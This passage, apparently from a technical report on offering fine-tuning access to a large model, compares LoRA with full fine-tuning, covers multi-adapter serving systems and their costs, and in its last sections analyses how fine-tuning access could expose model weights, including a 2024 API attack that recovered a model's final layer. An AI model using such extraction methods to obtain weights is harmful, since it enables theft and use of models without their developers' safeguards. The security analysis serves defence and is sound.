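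On small and medium datasets, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning learned at the same rate and reached about the same loss. Low-rank adapters followed the same curve at first, then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. Thinking Machines interprets this as the adapter running out of capacity. An adapter too small for its dataset keeps improving, but more slowly than full fine-tuning.

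LoRA matched full fine-tuning only with a learning rate about ten times as high. A sweep over 14 models gave a ratio of 9.8, and the team has no adequate theoretical explanation for it. Anyone who reuses the learning rate from full fine-tuning will get a poor adapter and may blame LoRA for it. The mistake is probably common in research too. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, checked 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. When Lee and colleagues tuned it for plain LoRA and nine supposedly better variants, the best scores of all ten were within 1–2% of one another.

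The choice of which matrices to adapt also matters. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention layers, where the model combines information from different tokens. Thinking Machines got much better results by adapting the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the weights. On Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward layers beat a rank-256 adapter on the attention layers, although both had about 250 million trained numbers. In the mixture-of-experts model, the team gave every expert its own adapter and divided the rank by eight, the number of experts active for each token. A service for the example model would probably also need adapters inside its experts, where most of its weights are.

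On 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA's performance dropped more than full fine-tuning's as the batch size grew, and raising the rank didn't help. The likely reason is that a product of two matrices is harder to optimize than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so this mainly matters to someone who wants to finish a large job quickly by spreading it over many GPUs.

Thinking Machines sells a training service and has an interest in cheap fine-tuning, but a broader study supports its main result. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights and on Llama models. LoRA recovered a median of 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning while training 3–13% as many numbers. The 3–13% range is much higher than 0.39% partly because, at a given rank, LoRA trains proportionally more numbers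 for a smaller matrix.

### Why reinforcement learning needs so little capacity

Thinking Machines found that a rank-1 adapter can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even though it can add only one pattern to each matrix's output. With Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods reached the same accuracy on two sets of problems. When the team trained Qwen3 8B on DeepMath, a larger and harder set, training progressed almost identically with full fine-tuning and with adapters of different ranks. Models trained either way learned to backtrack and check their own work.

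The explanation depends on how much information the training provides. In supervised fine-tuning, the model sees the correct next token at every position, and each token provides roughly one bit of new information. In the kind of reinforcement learning that Thinking Machines used, the model writes a whole answer and gets a single score, and training then makes the tokens of better answers more likely. Because the model wrote the answer itself, only the score provides new information about the task, and a score of right or wrong provides at most one bit.

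The experiment with about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each therefore provided at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million trained numbers, and earlier research suggests that a network can store about two bits in each, or about 6 million bits in total. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model, learned from 5.3 million attempts, which provided at most 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce that result. The argument doesn't cover reinforcement learning that scores individual steps or trains the model to predict its surroundings, because each attempt could then provide much more than one bit.

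Other tests mostly support the finding. Hugging Face repeated Thinking Machines' rank-1 experiment on SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. Over 500 steps, LoRA matched the rewards of full fine-tuning and used significantly less memory. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites an older experiment in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning when training Llama 7B on human preferences. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) directly measured how much information about the training data the adapter stored. At the same accuracy, supervised training left about three times as much there as reinforcement learning did.

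Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found that too high a rank can ruin this type of training. They trained Qwen3 8B on the hardest DeepMath problems and got 79.3% accuracy at rank 1, against 77.3% for full fine-tuning. That difference means little, because three runs of full fine-tuning averaged 73.2% and varied by several points. But accuracy fell to 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. Thinking Machines had seen no such collapse with the same base model. Kazakov and Javat attribute the disagreement to a combination of settings, including batch size, learning-rate schedule and length of training. They used the same learning rate for every rank, so tuning it for the high ranks might have prevented the collapse. Full fine-tuning did better on logic puzzles, scoring 19.1% against 11.8% for LoRA at rank 8, though they ran this test only once.

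### Where full fine-tuning still wins

LoRA most clearly underperforms full fine-tuning on very large datasets. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two ways on both code and mathematics. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. Instruction tuning used at most about 100 million tokens of questions and answers, which could be repeated several times. The team tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning. The table shows the best scores on a standard test of programming or school mathematics.

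| Training data | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, 20 billion tokens of text | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematics, 20 billion tokens of text | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Code, 73 million tokens of questions and answers | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics, 103 million tokens of questions and answers | 63.4% | 64.2% |

An adapter's storage capacity roughly explains this pattern. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* puts a rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-weight model at about 40 million trained numbers, which can store about 80 million bits (10 megabytes). A rank-256 adapter is sixteen times as large and can store about 1.3 billion bits. If each token takes one bit to store, that is far too little for 20 billion tokens of text but ample for 100 million tokens of questions and answers.

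The estimate predicts results less well at lower ranks. A rank-64 adapter should hold about 320 million bits, more than enough for the 73 million tokens of code questions, yet after four passes through them it scored 41.7%, while full fine-tuning scored 47.0%. Having enough capacity doesn't guarantee that training will use it well. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it can't yet predict accurately when LoRA will fall short.

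Long reasoning examples are another difficult case for LoRA. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight mathematics model on 350,000 examples of up to 32,000 tokens each. No version of LoRA at rank 64 or 256 surpassed full fine-tuning, including one with ten times the learning rate.

The most serious challenge to the claim that LoRA matches full fine-tuning comes from tasks with little data. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 and 8 billion weights to guide customers through procedures with many branches. In one task, an agent had to handle insurance claims according to a flowchart with 55 nodes, learning only from 2,700 example conversations. Another AI model scored how well the agent handled the procedure, from 1 to 5. Full fine-tuning scored 4.47, LoRA at rank 32 scored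 1.90, and LoRA at rank 128 scored 2.10. The gap was much smaller on a simpler technical-support task, where full fine-tuning scored 4.50 and LoRA at rank 128 scored 4.14.

In the travel-booking task, LoRA had a lower loss per token than full fine-tuning on conversations it hadn't seen (0.81 against 0.89), but it followed the procedure much less well, producing fluent conversations that skipped steps or ended too early. Thinking Machines measured log loss in its supervised experiments, and by that measure LoRA would have looked better here. Equal loss is therefore weak evidence that two models will behave equally well in a long task where a single mistake matters.

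Dennis and colleagues also examined how full fine-tuning had changed the weights. The best possible rank-128 approximation would capture only 43–51% of the change, measured by squared size. But this doesn't prove that the task requires a high rank. Biderman and colleagues, who found similarly high ranks in their own models, point out that full fine-tuning may produce a complicated change even when a simpler one would work.

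A bigger weakness is that Dennis and colleagues tried only one learning rate for LoRA, ten times the rate for full fine-tuning, in line with the rule from Thinking Machines. They argue that another rate wouldn't have helped, because the loss on unseen conversations had reached its minimum and begun to rise. This argument is unconvincing because their own results show that loss is a poor predictor of success at the task.

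Fireworks AI, which sells both LoRA and full fine-tuning, compared them by training Qwen3.5-9B on artificial tasks whose answers a program can check. When the model had to execute short programs step by step, full fine-tuning at first led by 31 percentage points. Tuning the learning rate eliminated that lead, and LoRA then got 475 of 480 exactly right, compared with 474 for full fine-tuning. In a task borrowed from chip design, training on ten times as many distinct examples roughly doubled LoRA's share of valid answers, while quadrupling the rank changed it by one point. Rank mattered more in a task borrowed from compilers, where raising it from 32 to 128 added eight points and closed most of the gap with full fine-tuning.

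After tuning, full fine-tuning kept a lead only when a single model was trained on all three tasks within the training budget for one task. It scored 4.29 points higher than the best adapter and took 8.6% more GPU time. The lead disappeared with three times the budget. Fireworks AI ran the small-budget comparison only once, but the result suggests that full fine-tuning works better when each task has few examples.

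Full fine-tuning can change a model more than LoRA can, but it also tends to make the model forget more of what it had already learned. In experiments by Biderman and colleagues, a model fully fine-tuned on 20 billion tokens of code scored 54.5% on tests of language understanding and common sense, while one trained with LoRA at rank 256 scored 61.7%. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, although at high learning rates it forgot more. A customer who wants a modest change to a capable model may therefore be better off with LoRA even if both methods cost the same.

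### Whom an adapter-only service would fail

The clearest case is a customer who wants to teach a model a large amount of new material, such as tens of billions of tokens of text in a language the base model barely knows, or of code in a private programming language. At two bits per trained number, the 3.9-billion-number adapter for the example model could store about 7.8 billion bits. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) confirms on a much smaller scale that an adapter's capacity for new facts is finite and grows with its rank. The provider could raise the rank to 256, but the adapter would then have about 62 billion trained numbers. Training it would take an extra terabyte of memory, and the file would be about 125 gigabytes in 16-bit form, an eighth the size of the model as served.

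LoRA may also disappoint customers with complicated procedures, though the evidence is weaker. An insurer whose agent must follow a 55-node flowchart has good reason to try several learning rates and more varied examples, and to test the adapter on whole conversations, before paying about $31,000 a month for a private copy of the model. Most of the comparisons used models with 3 to 9 billion weights, and a much larger model may need less training to follow the same flowchart.

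Evaluators are usually well within LoRA's limits, because they work with a few million tokens or use reinforcement learning. But an evaluator who used the wrong learning rate, or a rank at which training collapses, might conclude that a model can't do something dangerous when the training had failed. A service for evaluators should therefore let them choose the learning rate and the rank.

LoRA is a poor substitute when a researcher wants to study full fine-tuning itself. For example, a researcher might want to know whether a developer's later training would erase a safety behaviour. Even if the behaviour survives LoRA training, full fine-tuning could still erase it, because LoRA tends to preserve more of what a model has already learned.

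## Running many adapters on one base model

An adapter saves its owner the cost of a private copy of the base model only if the provider can run it on a copy that other customers are using at the same time. Ordinary batching doesn't allow this because it requires identical weights for every request. In the autumn of 2023, two research teams published systems, Punica and S-LoRA, that batch requests for different adapters. The serving program vLLM now uses methods from both, according to *PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026).

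### The path of a request

Suppose an insurer has trained an adapter to sort claims, and its website sends the provider a request containing the text of a claim and the name of the adapter. In the system described in *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023), a scheduler tracks every GPU's batch and free memory, and sends the request to the GPU with the largest batch that still has room. This keeps batches full and lets the other GPUs fall idle, so the provider can use them for something else. Punica allowed at most 32 requests in a batch, because larger batches slowed every answer and added little output.

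The GPU already holds the base model, but it may not hold the insurer's adapter. In that case, the server copies the adapter from the machine's ordinary (CPU) memory, after fetching it from storage if necessary. In Punica, the copy from CPU memory took about 2 milliseconds and a decoding step took about 30 milliseconds, so the GPU kept working for other customers during the copy, and the new request joined the batch at the next step.

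The model then has to apply the adapter. Leaving out the scaling constant, the tuned output for an input x is (W + BA)x, which equals Wx + B(Ax). Suppose the batch contains 32 requests, each for a different adapter of rank 16, and W has 8,192 rows and columns. The GPU multiplies all 32 inputs by W in one operation and reads W from memory once. It then multiplies each input by that customer's A, which gives 16 numbers, and multiplies those by the customer's B, which gives 8,192 numbers to add to the output. For each request, the adapter takes 262,144 multiplications, compared with 67.1 million for W.

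GPUs are inefficient when they run many small, unrelated multiplications one after another. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote code that groups requests by adapter and runs all the A multiplications in one operation and all the B multiplications in another. On an A100, an older Nvidia GPU, the adapter calculation for one matrix took 37 microseconds for a single request and 116 microseconds for 64 requests that each used a different adapter.

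### Why merging destroys the sharing

Hu and colleagues recommended merging an adapter into W before serving. But merging changes nearly every number in W, so each adapter then needs its own full matrix. For the batch of 32, the GPU would have to read 32 full matrices, about 2.1 gigabytes at one byte per weight. With separate adapters, it reads W once and 32 small pairs of matrices, about 84 megabytes in total. The results are mathematically the same, but only separate adapters let all customers share the large calculation with W.

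Hu and colleagues also suggested keeping one copy of the model and switching customers by subtracting one adapter and adding the next. This saves memory, but the model can serve only one adapter at a time. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compared this merging method with keeping adapters separate, on a model with 7 billion weights. Merging was faster with one adapter but slower with more than two, mainly because switching took time and left the GPU partly idle. Merging therefore suits a customer with enough traffic to keep a replica busy on its own.

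### The tests of 2023

Chen and colleagues tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, using rank-16 adapters on all the large matrices. The adapters contained random numbers, which doesn't affect speed. The team sent requests with the lengths of real chatbot conversations and varied how they were spread across adapters, from one adapter for all requests to a different adapter for each. On one A100, Punica produced 1,044 tokens per second with the 7-billion-weight model and 693 with the 13-billion-weight model, regardless of how the requests were spread.

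The 70-billion-weight model ran on eight A100s and produced 441 to 446 tokens per second. vLLM, which couldn't yet batch across adapters, produced only 21 to 25 when requests used different adapters. Chen and colleagues report an overall twelvefold gain over existing systems, but this mostly reflects the benefit of batching. A more useful comparison for a provider is with the base model alone in vLLM, which produced 457 tokens per second. Compared with the base model alone, serving many adapters reduced throughput by 2–4% on the largest model, 8% on the smallest and 12% on the middle one.

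S-LoRA is designed to serve many more adapters than a GPU can hold. It keeps them all in main memory, predicts from the queue which ones the next batch will need, and copies those to the GPU in advance. Adapters and the KV cache share one pool of GPU memory, so when fewer adapters are in use, the cache has room for more conversations.

On a single A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, S-LoRA served 8.05 requests per second with five rank-8 adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model, and 7.61 with 2,000 adapters. vLLM, using a separate copy of the model with each adapter merged in, served 2.04 requests per second with five adapters and ran out of memory with 100. S-LoRA slowed only slightly because the batch size limits how many adapters are in use at once, however many are stored in main memory.

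These results come from favourable conditions. The prompts and answers in the main tests had at most 512 tokens each, and a few popular adapters received much of the traffic. The test with a realistic traffic pattern used only about 26 adapters, and the tests with a 70-billion-weight model used ten. Sheng and colleagues showed that a server can store many adapters without slowing down, but they did not show how it performs when the adapters are large relative to its free memory.

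### How many adapters fit beside the example model

Eight H200s have 128 gigabytes left after loading the example model. If adapters took all of it, 128 adapters of 1 gigabyte or twelve of 10 gigabytes would fit, but the model could not answer anybody, because the KV cache needs the same memory. At about 0.35 gigabytes per conversation, the trade-off is as follows:

| Adapters on the GPUs | Conversations at once, 1 GB adapters | Conversations at once, 10 GB adapters |
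|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 360 |
| 10 | 340 | 80 |
| 50 | 220 | Do not fit |
| 100 | 80 | Do not fit |

If every conversation uses a different adapter, the replica can hold about 94 conversations with 1-gigabyte adapters and twelve with 10-gigabyte adapters.

Both sizes are realistic. In 16-bit form, an adapter for the example model takes up about half a gigabyte per unit of rank, so 1 gigabyte corresponds to rank 2 and 10 gigabytes to rank 20. If a provider follows Thinking Machines and divides a nominal rank of 16 by the eight active experts, most of the adapter has rank 2 and the file is close to 1 gigabyte. If the provider instead uses rank 16 in every expert, the file is about 8 gigabytes.

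It could be even larger, because the estimate assumes matrices with 8,192 rows and columns. Experts often have smaller matrices, for which an adapter is proportionally larger. *MinT* (2026), which describes Mind Lab's training and serving system of the same name, reports that a rank-16 adapter for a mixture of experts with 30 billion weights took up 1.69 gigabytes, or 2.8% of the full model's size. At that proportion, an adapter for the example model would take up about 55 gigabytes, and only two would fit.

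Sharing a replica is still much cheaper with 1-gigabyte adapters. A hundred customers who each use a million output tokens a day need about 1,160 tokens per second on average. A replica with all hundred adapters loaded and 80 conversations in progress can produce at most about 3,200 tokens per second. One replica at $31,104 a month could therefore replace a hundred. Each customer's share would be $311 a month, or about $10 per million tokens instead of $1,040. If all the traffic fell within the same eight hours, the provider would need a second replica or would have to unload some adapters to make room for more conversations.

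Evaluators would save less because they have fewer versions sharing the base model. Five fully fine-tuned versions kept loaded for three weeks cost about $109,000, compared with about $22,000 for five adapters on one replica.

A provider could reduce the cost further by sending adapter requests to the replicas that run its public service, since both use the same base weights. In principle, this would bring the cost close to the $0.50 per million tokens of a 128-GPU deployment. But Punica and S-LoRA ran each model on at most eight GPUs, and neither tested a mixture-of-experts model.

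### Training on a shared base model

Customers can also share the base model during training. Tinker, the low-level training API from Thinking Machines, is built around this. The user runs an ordinary program on a computer without a GPU and, according to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, mainly uses three calls:

- `forward_backward` sends examples and a choice of loss function to the servers, which run both passes and add up the gradients for the user's adapter.
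- `optim_step` makes the servers change the adapter according to those gradients.
- `sample` returns text generated by the model with the adapter as it now stands.

For supervised fine-tuning, the program alternates between `forward_backward` and `optim_step`. For reinforcement learning, it calls `sample` to get the model's attempts at a task, scores them on the user's machine, and sends the attempts and scores back with `forward_backward`.

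A November 2025 copy of Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation* lists three ready-made loss functions. Users can also write their own based on the model's token probabilities, but this requires an extra forward pass. The maximum adapter rank was then 128.

A group of servers holds the base model and works in what Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* calls clock cycles. In each cycle, the group runs forward and backward passes and an optimizer step for several adapters, often from different users. LoRA tends to learn best with small batches. One user's small batch would leave the machines mostly idle, but other users' examples use the spare capacity. Thinking Machines says it uses LoRA because it lets users share the same pool of machines, which lowers costs.

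Sharing makes each user's training slower because even a small batch takes a full cycle. A program that sends `forward_backward` and `optim_step` at once needs one cycle per update, but a program that waits for the result of `forward_backward` before sending `optim_step` misses the next cycle and needs three.

Memory limits how many users can train at the same time. The two eight-GPU machines needed for LoRA training of the example model have about 256 gigabytes left after loading the weights. Each rank-16 adapter takes about 62 gigabytes, so at most four would fit, with almost no room for activations. To serve more users, the provider has to add GPUs or move inactive adapters elsewhere.

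In MinT, which accepts the same calls as Tinker, each group of training machines works on one adapter at a time. To switch adapters, it moves the current one, along with its gradients and optimizer records, off the GPUs to ordinary memory or storage, then loads the next one with its own. The base model stays on the GPUs. *MinT* argues that one user's reinforcement learning usually involves enough text on its own to keep the GPUs busy.

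Mind Lab measured the gain by running three reinforcement-learning jobs on one base model. On a 4-billion-weight model, the jobs finished 1.77 times as fast when run together as when run one after another. On the 30-billion-weight mixture of experts, they finished 1.45 times as fast. Peak memory was the same either way. Most of the gain came from running one job on the base model while another would have left it idle.

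Outsiders can build such a service too. Moritz and Griggs describe SkyRL tx, an open-source program modelled on Tinker, as an inference engine that can also run backward passes. Each engine holds one base model and many adapters, and it batches requests from different users.

### From training to serving

In reinforcement learning, the model generates new attempts after each update, so the system repeatedly sends the updated adapter from the training software to the serving software. *MinT* compares two ways to do this. One sends only the adapter to a server that already holds the base model. The other merges the adapter into the base model, writes a complete checkpoint and loads that. Sending only the adapter made this step 18.3 times faster on the 4-billion-weight model and 2.85 times faster on the 30-billion-weight one.

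These figures include the time the model took to generate text after the handoff. For the smaller model, loading alone took 0.036 seconds with a separate adapter and 71.8 seconds with a merged model. For the larger one, it took 46.5 and 402 seconds. Once loaded, however, the merged models generated text faster, at 20.6 tokens per second compared with 15.6 for the smaller model, and 6.9 compared with 5.7 for the larger. Separate adapters should therefore have less of an advantage in jobs that generate a lot of text after each update.

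The adapter for the larger model was only 1.69 gigabytes but took 46.5 seconds to load, a rate of about 36 megabytes per second. The hardware can move data hundreds of times faster. Loading is probably slow because the software has to create and register each of the adapter's many tensors, which are small tables of numbers. Even a rank-1 adapter for this model has 37,248 of them, because every expert in every layer has its own.

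Mind Lab packed the same numbers into 672 larger tensors. The file shrank by only 5%, but the serving engine loaded it 8.5 to 8.7 times faster, in about 0.16 seconds instead of 1.4. This measurement covers only loading inside the engine. A customer's wait also includes the queue, the transfer from storage and the time to generate the answer.

### A million adapters in storage

Mind Lab also built a catalog of one million packed rank-1 adapters for the 30-billion-weight model. Building it took 38.5 hours, or about seven adapters per second, so the company almost certainly did not train each one separately. It then opened 256 of them as a check and found no errors. At about 106 megabytes each, the million adapters take up 106 terabytes, which would cost about $1,500 a month in Nebius's standard object storage. A million merged checkpoints would cost about $855,000 a month.

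The number that a server can use at once is far smaller. Mind Lab's four-GPU server held up to 550 adapters in ordinary memory, and in the largest test its GPUs ran 64 different ones in the same batch. Each adapter took up 587 megabytes in ordinary memory, more than five times the size of its file. A machine with 2,048 gigabytes of ordinary memory, like those in the September tender, should hold about 2,000 adapters of 1 gigabyte, but it would hold fewer than 400 if they expanded in memory as much as MinT's did.

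The server was also slow. With 64 adapters already loaded, every request got its first token within five seconds at up to two requests per second, but only 72% did at four. An ordinary vLLM server with a catalog of 1,000 adapters began 95% of its answers within 0.8 seconds at four requests per second. Mind Lab cautions that the two tests aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that a provider with a few hundred customers may be better off with the simpler system.

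The evidence is thinnest for very large models. MinT's training and serving code has run on models with more than a trillion weights, split across many GPUs, but the only published result at that size is a single reinforcement-learning run of Kimi K2 on 64 H800 GPUs, in which the reward on an arithmetic game rose. The run shows that one can train an adapter for a model as large as the example model and generate text with it during training, but not how fast such a model would answer a hundred customers with different adapters. The developer measured all the timings for multi-adapter serving on the 30-billion-weight model with rank-1 adapters.

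### Slow first requests

The first request for an adapter that isn't in memory can take much longer than later ones. In *MinT*, before Mind Lab introduced packing, requests for 16 different adapters that weren't in memory arrived together. The engine loaded the adapters one after another, so the first was ready after 1.4 seconds and the last after 23.

Adding adapters can also delay answers to existing customers. In one test, Mind Lab added 16 adapters to a running server and sent requests for them at once. Before that, 95% of answers to existing customers began within 0.55 seconds, compared with 20.8 seconds afterwards. One company's chatbot would have become slower to respond because another company had released a new version.

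Mind Lab's remedy is to load a new adapter gradually in the background and accept requests for it only when it is ready, so the first requests don't have to wait for loading. But preparing 32 adapters this way took 409 seconds, even with packed files. Faster loading caused longer waits for existing customers, including dozens of more than 20 seconds in some tests. A delay of several minutes hardly matters to a company that updates its adapter once a week, but it could be the slowest part of the work for a researcher who wants to train an adapter, query it and train it again.

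A provider can avoid many slow starts by sending requests for the same adapter to the same server, where the adapter is probably still in memory. This works for adapters with regular traffic, but one used once a month will nearly always start slowly.

### What mixed adapters cost during generation

The 2023 tests suggested that mixing adapters in a batch slows the model very little, but newer measurements show a larger slowdown. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B in vLLM on one H100 with up to 32 requests in a batch. The base model alone produced 3,606 tokens per second. A method that uses no adapter while the model writes its answer stayed near that speed with 32 adapters. It was 1.93 times as fast as ordinary LoRA, so ordinary LoRA must have run at roughly half the speed of the base model.

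Much of the difference is probably due to the rest of the system becoming faster. At 1,044 tokens per second with 32 requests in a batch, Punica took about 31 milliseconds per step. At 3,606 tokens per second, a step with the same batch size takes about 9 milliseconds. An adapter calculation of a few milliseconds added little to the step time in 2023 but can now double it.

Lanpouthakoun and colleagues blame memory traffic. During prefill, the GPU can use each adapter weight it reads for many tokens, but during decoding it has to read a different adapter for every token in the batch. For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, 128 rank-16 adapters in 16-bit form take up as much memory as the matrix itself at one byte per weight.

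But the speed test used rank-1 adapters of about 5 megabytes each, so thirty-two of them add only about 1% to the base model's 16 gigabytes. Reading so little extra data can't halve the speed. The larger cause is probably the overhead of running many tiny operations, and better software might reduce that overhead.

The proposed method, PreFT, applies the adapter only while the model processes the prompt, a stage called prefill. The base model then writes the answer without the adapter, but it reads the KV cache computed with the adapter during prefill, so the adapter still influences the answer. With 512 adapters on Llama 3.1 70B and four H100s, prefill-only LoRA was 1.87 times as fast as ordinary LoRA, and a prefill-only version of another method, ReFT, was 1.9 times as fast.

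Using adapters only during prefill somewhat reduces quality. After instruction training of Llama 3.1 8B, prefill-only LoRA scored 46.5 on average at rank 1, compared with 49.6 for ordinary LoRA. At rank 64 the scores were almost equal, at 49.6 and 49.7. The higher rank reduces speed only slightly, because the adapter is idle during decoding. In reinforcement learning, prefill-only adapters came close to ordinary ones on harder mathematics problems and on code, but did worse on school mathematics.

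Sheng and colleagues earlier suggested batching requests for the same adapter together where possible, which requires no new training method and reduces the number of adapters the GPU needs at once. Customers with unpopular adapters may then wait longer.

It isn't clear how much mixed adapters would slow down the example model. Each token needs only the parts of its adapter that belong to its active experts, which reduces the data to read. But the adapter also has many more pieces than one for a dense model, and Lanpouthakoun and colleagues tested speed only on dense models. If speed fell by half, the hundred customers in the earlier example would need one replica with evenly spread traffic, or three if they all worked the same eight hours. Either would still be far cheaper than a hundred replicas.

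### New code for each new architecture

In the 2024 exchange, a commenter said that LoRA might not be available for a new model for some time, even inside the company that made it. BA can be added to any matrix W, but the software that does this depends on where each matrix is, how the GPUs divide it, and which piece of the adapter belongs with which part, all of which can change with a new model design.

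In a mixture of experts, for instance, different GPUs hold different experts during training, each with its own piece of the adapter. After training, MinT has to collect the pieces, remove duplicates and arrange them in the form that the serving software expects. In reinforcement learning, tiny numerical differences between the training software and the serving software can also send the same token to different experts, so training would evaluate the token with experts the model didn't use when generating its output. MinT therefore records which experts the model used for each token and makes the training software use the same ones.

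GLM-5, a Chinese model released in 2026, required still more work. Its attention layers select which earlier tokens to read, and small numerical differences can change that selection too. According to *MinT*, Mind Lab had to change the training code, decide which of the new matrices should get adapters, and write new code to load the adapters into vLLM and convert the model between formats. Mind Lab still can't reproduce every selection during training, so it leaves out tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two programs.

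This makes the commenter's claim plausible, though MinT gives no figures for how long the work took. GLM-5's technical report dates from February 2026, and by May Mind Lab had trained an adapter for its successor, GLM-5.1, so an outside team needed a few months at most. The company that designs a model has an advantage, because its engineers know the architecture long before release and can write the adapter code alongside the rest. But they may also be busiest before release, and a company that doesn't use LoRA in its own work has little reason to finish the code by then.

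Some of this work would be necessary even without LoRA, because mismatched experts and attention choices also disturb reinforcement learning with full fine-tuning. A company whose adapter code isn't ready can still give an evaluator a fully fine-tuned copy of the model. For the example model, this costs about $648 for an hour of training and $43 for each hour that the evaluator uses the copy.

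## How fine-tuning access can expose the model's weights

Sharing one base model makes fine-tuning affordable, but it also lets outsiders send data and training instructions to the servers that hold the model's weights, the company's most valuable file. Stein-Perlman granted in 2024 that companies might reasonably worry about leaks. Fine-tuning access can expose five different things, and how much companies should worry depends on which of them leaks.

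A leak of the weights does the most damage, since the company can't take them back. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a stolen frontier model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief could also run it without the company's safeguards or monitoring.

The architecture (the number, size and arrangement of the model's layers) is so much smaller than the weights that an engineer can memorise it. A competitor can also copy a model's behaviour by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) note in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that the copy usually performs significantly worse than the original.

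Customers have secrets too, including their training examples, prompts and adapters, and these may be on machines that other customers use. Finally, anyone who gets access to a model before its release learns that it exists and what it can do, even if no file leaves the company.

### What each form of access exposes

Every form of access exposes the model's behaviour, because the customer sees its answers. Access before release always exposes the existence of the model. The other three risks depend on what the customer receives:

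| Form of access | Weights | Architecture | Other customers' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | At risk if software mixes up requests |
| Answers with token probabilities | One layer, in a 2024 attack | Width of the layers | Same risk |
| Managed fine-tuning API | Depends on the detail of its answers and reports | Little | Uploaded examples are also at risk |
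| Low-level training API | Possibly more, if users can choose any loss function | Little | Uploaded examples are also at risk |
| Downloaded adapter | Only the correction | Shape of every adapted layer | None |
| Full copy or merged checkpoint | Everything | Everything | None |
| Model hosted on the customer's machines | Everything, unless the hardware protects it | Everything, unless the hardware protects it | None |

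Sharing a replica creates risks for other customers. The replica holds many customers' adapters and conversations at once, so a software fault could apply the wrong adapter or send an answer to the wrong person. Even when the software works correctly, response times can reveal a little about what other customers are doing. Mind Lab's test showed that adding adapters to a running server can make existing customers wait much longer for their answers. A customer who saw such a delay could guess that someone else had just deployed something new, though not what it was. A private replica avoids both problems, but costs light users about a hundred times as much.

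### The layer that researchers recovered in 2024

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that an ordinary API customer could recover some of a private model's weights. For less than $20, they recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The recovered layers were mathematically equivalent to the originals but not identical number for number. They also confirmed the models' widths, the lengths of their internal lists of numbers, as 1,024 and 2,048. The team recovered only the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for less than $200, and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost less than $2,000.

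The method worked on APIs that returned detailed token probabilities or let customers adjust them. Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, got OpenAI's approval before extracting its layers, and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

If the example model had a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its final layer would contain about 820 million weights, or 0.08% of the total. Nobody could run the model with those alone. A greater worry is that later attacks could recover more of the weights. Most of the experts RAND consulted agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain, both then and in the future.

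This result creates a conflict for fine-tuning services, because researchers often need the detail that makes such attacks possible. A custom loss function in Tinker, for example, works on token probabilities. For well-protected systems, RAND's recommendations include adding a little random noise to the probabilities returned to users. The noise should do little harm to an evaluator who averages results over thousands of answers, but it would be more of a nuisance to someone trying to work out why a new training method fails.

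### Why an adapter reveals less than a merged checkpoint

A merged checkpoint contains W + BA for every adapted matrix, so whoever holds it has a working model with nearly all the abilities of the original. If they also have the adapter, they can subtract BA to recover the provider's original weights, apart from small rounding errors. For security purposes, giving a customer a merged checkpoint or a fully fine-tuned copy is the same as giving away the model.

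An adapter contains only A and B. A has as many columns as W, and B has as many rows, so the file shows the shape of every matrix that has an adapter. It can also show how many layers and experts the model has. For instance, Mind Lab's rank-1 adapter for a 30-billion-weight model has 37,248 tensors. That is exactly the number needed for 48 layers, each with four attention matrices and 128 experts of three matrices, if every matrix has an A and a B. This model's design is already public, but a customer who downloaded an adapter for a secret model would learn the model's width for free, a measurement that cost Carlini and colleagues up to $200.

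A provider that wants to hide its architecture can keep adapters on its own servers. The customer loses little, because the adapter is useless without the provider's base model.

Adapters may also reveal something about the weights, because training calculates A and B from signals that have passed through W. But a single adapter is too small to contain much of W. In the earlier rank-16 example, A and B together have only about 0.4% as many numbers as W. This small size is a good reason to expect little leakage, but it doesn't prove that a determined customer could learn nothing, because a customer may train hundreds of adapters.

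Theft of an adapter is probably a greater risk to its owner than to the provider. At two bits per trained number, a rank-16 adapter for the example model could store almost a gigabyte of information, while ten million tokens of training text take up about 40 megabytes. An insurer's adapter could therefore contain details of real claims, so the provider should protect it as carefully as the training data.

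### More machines and more people

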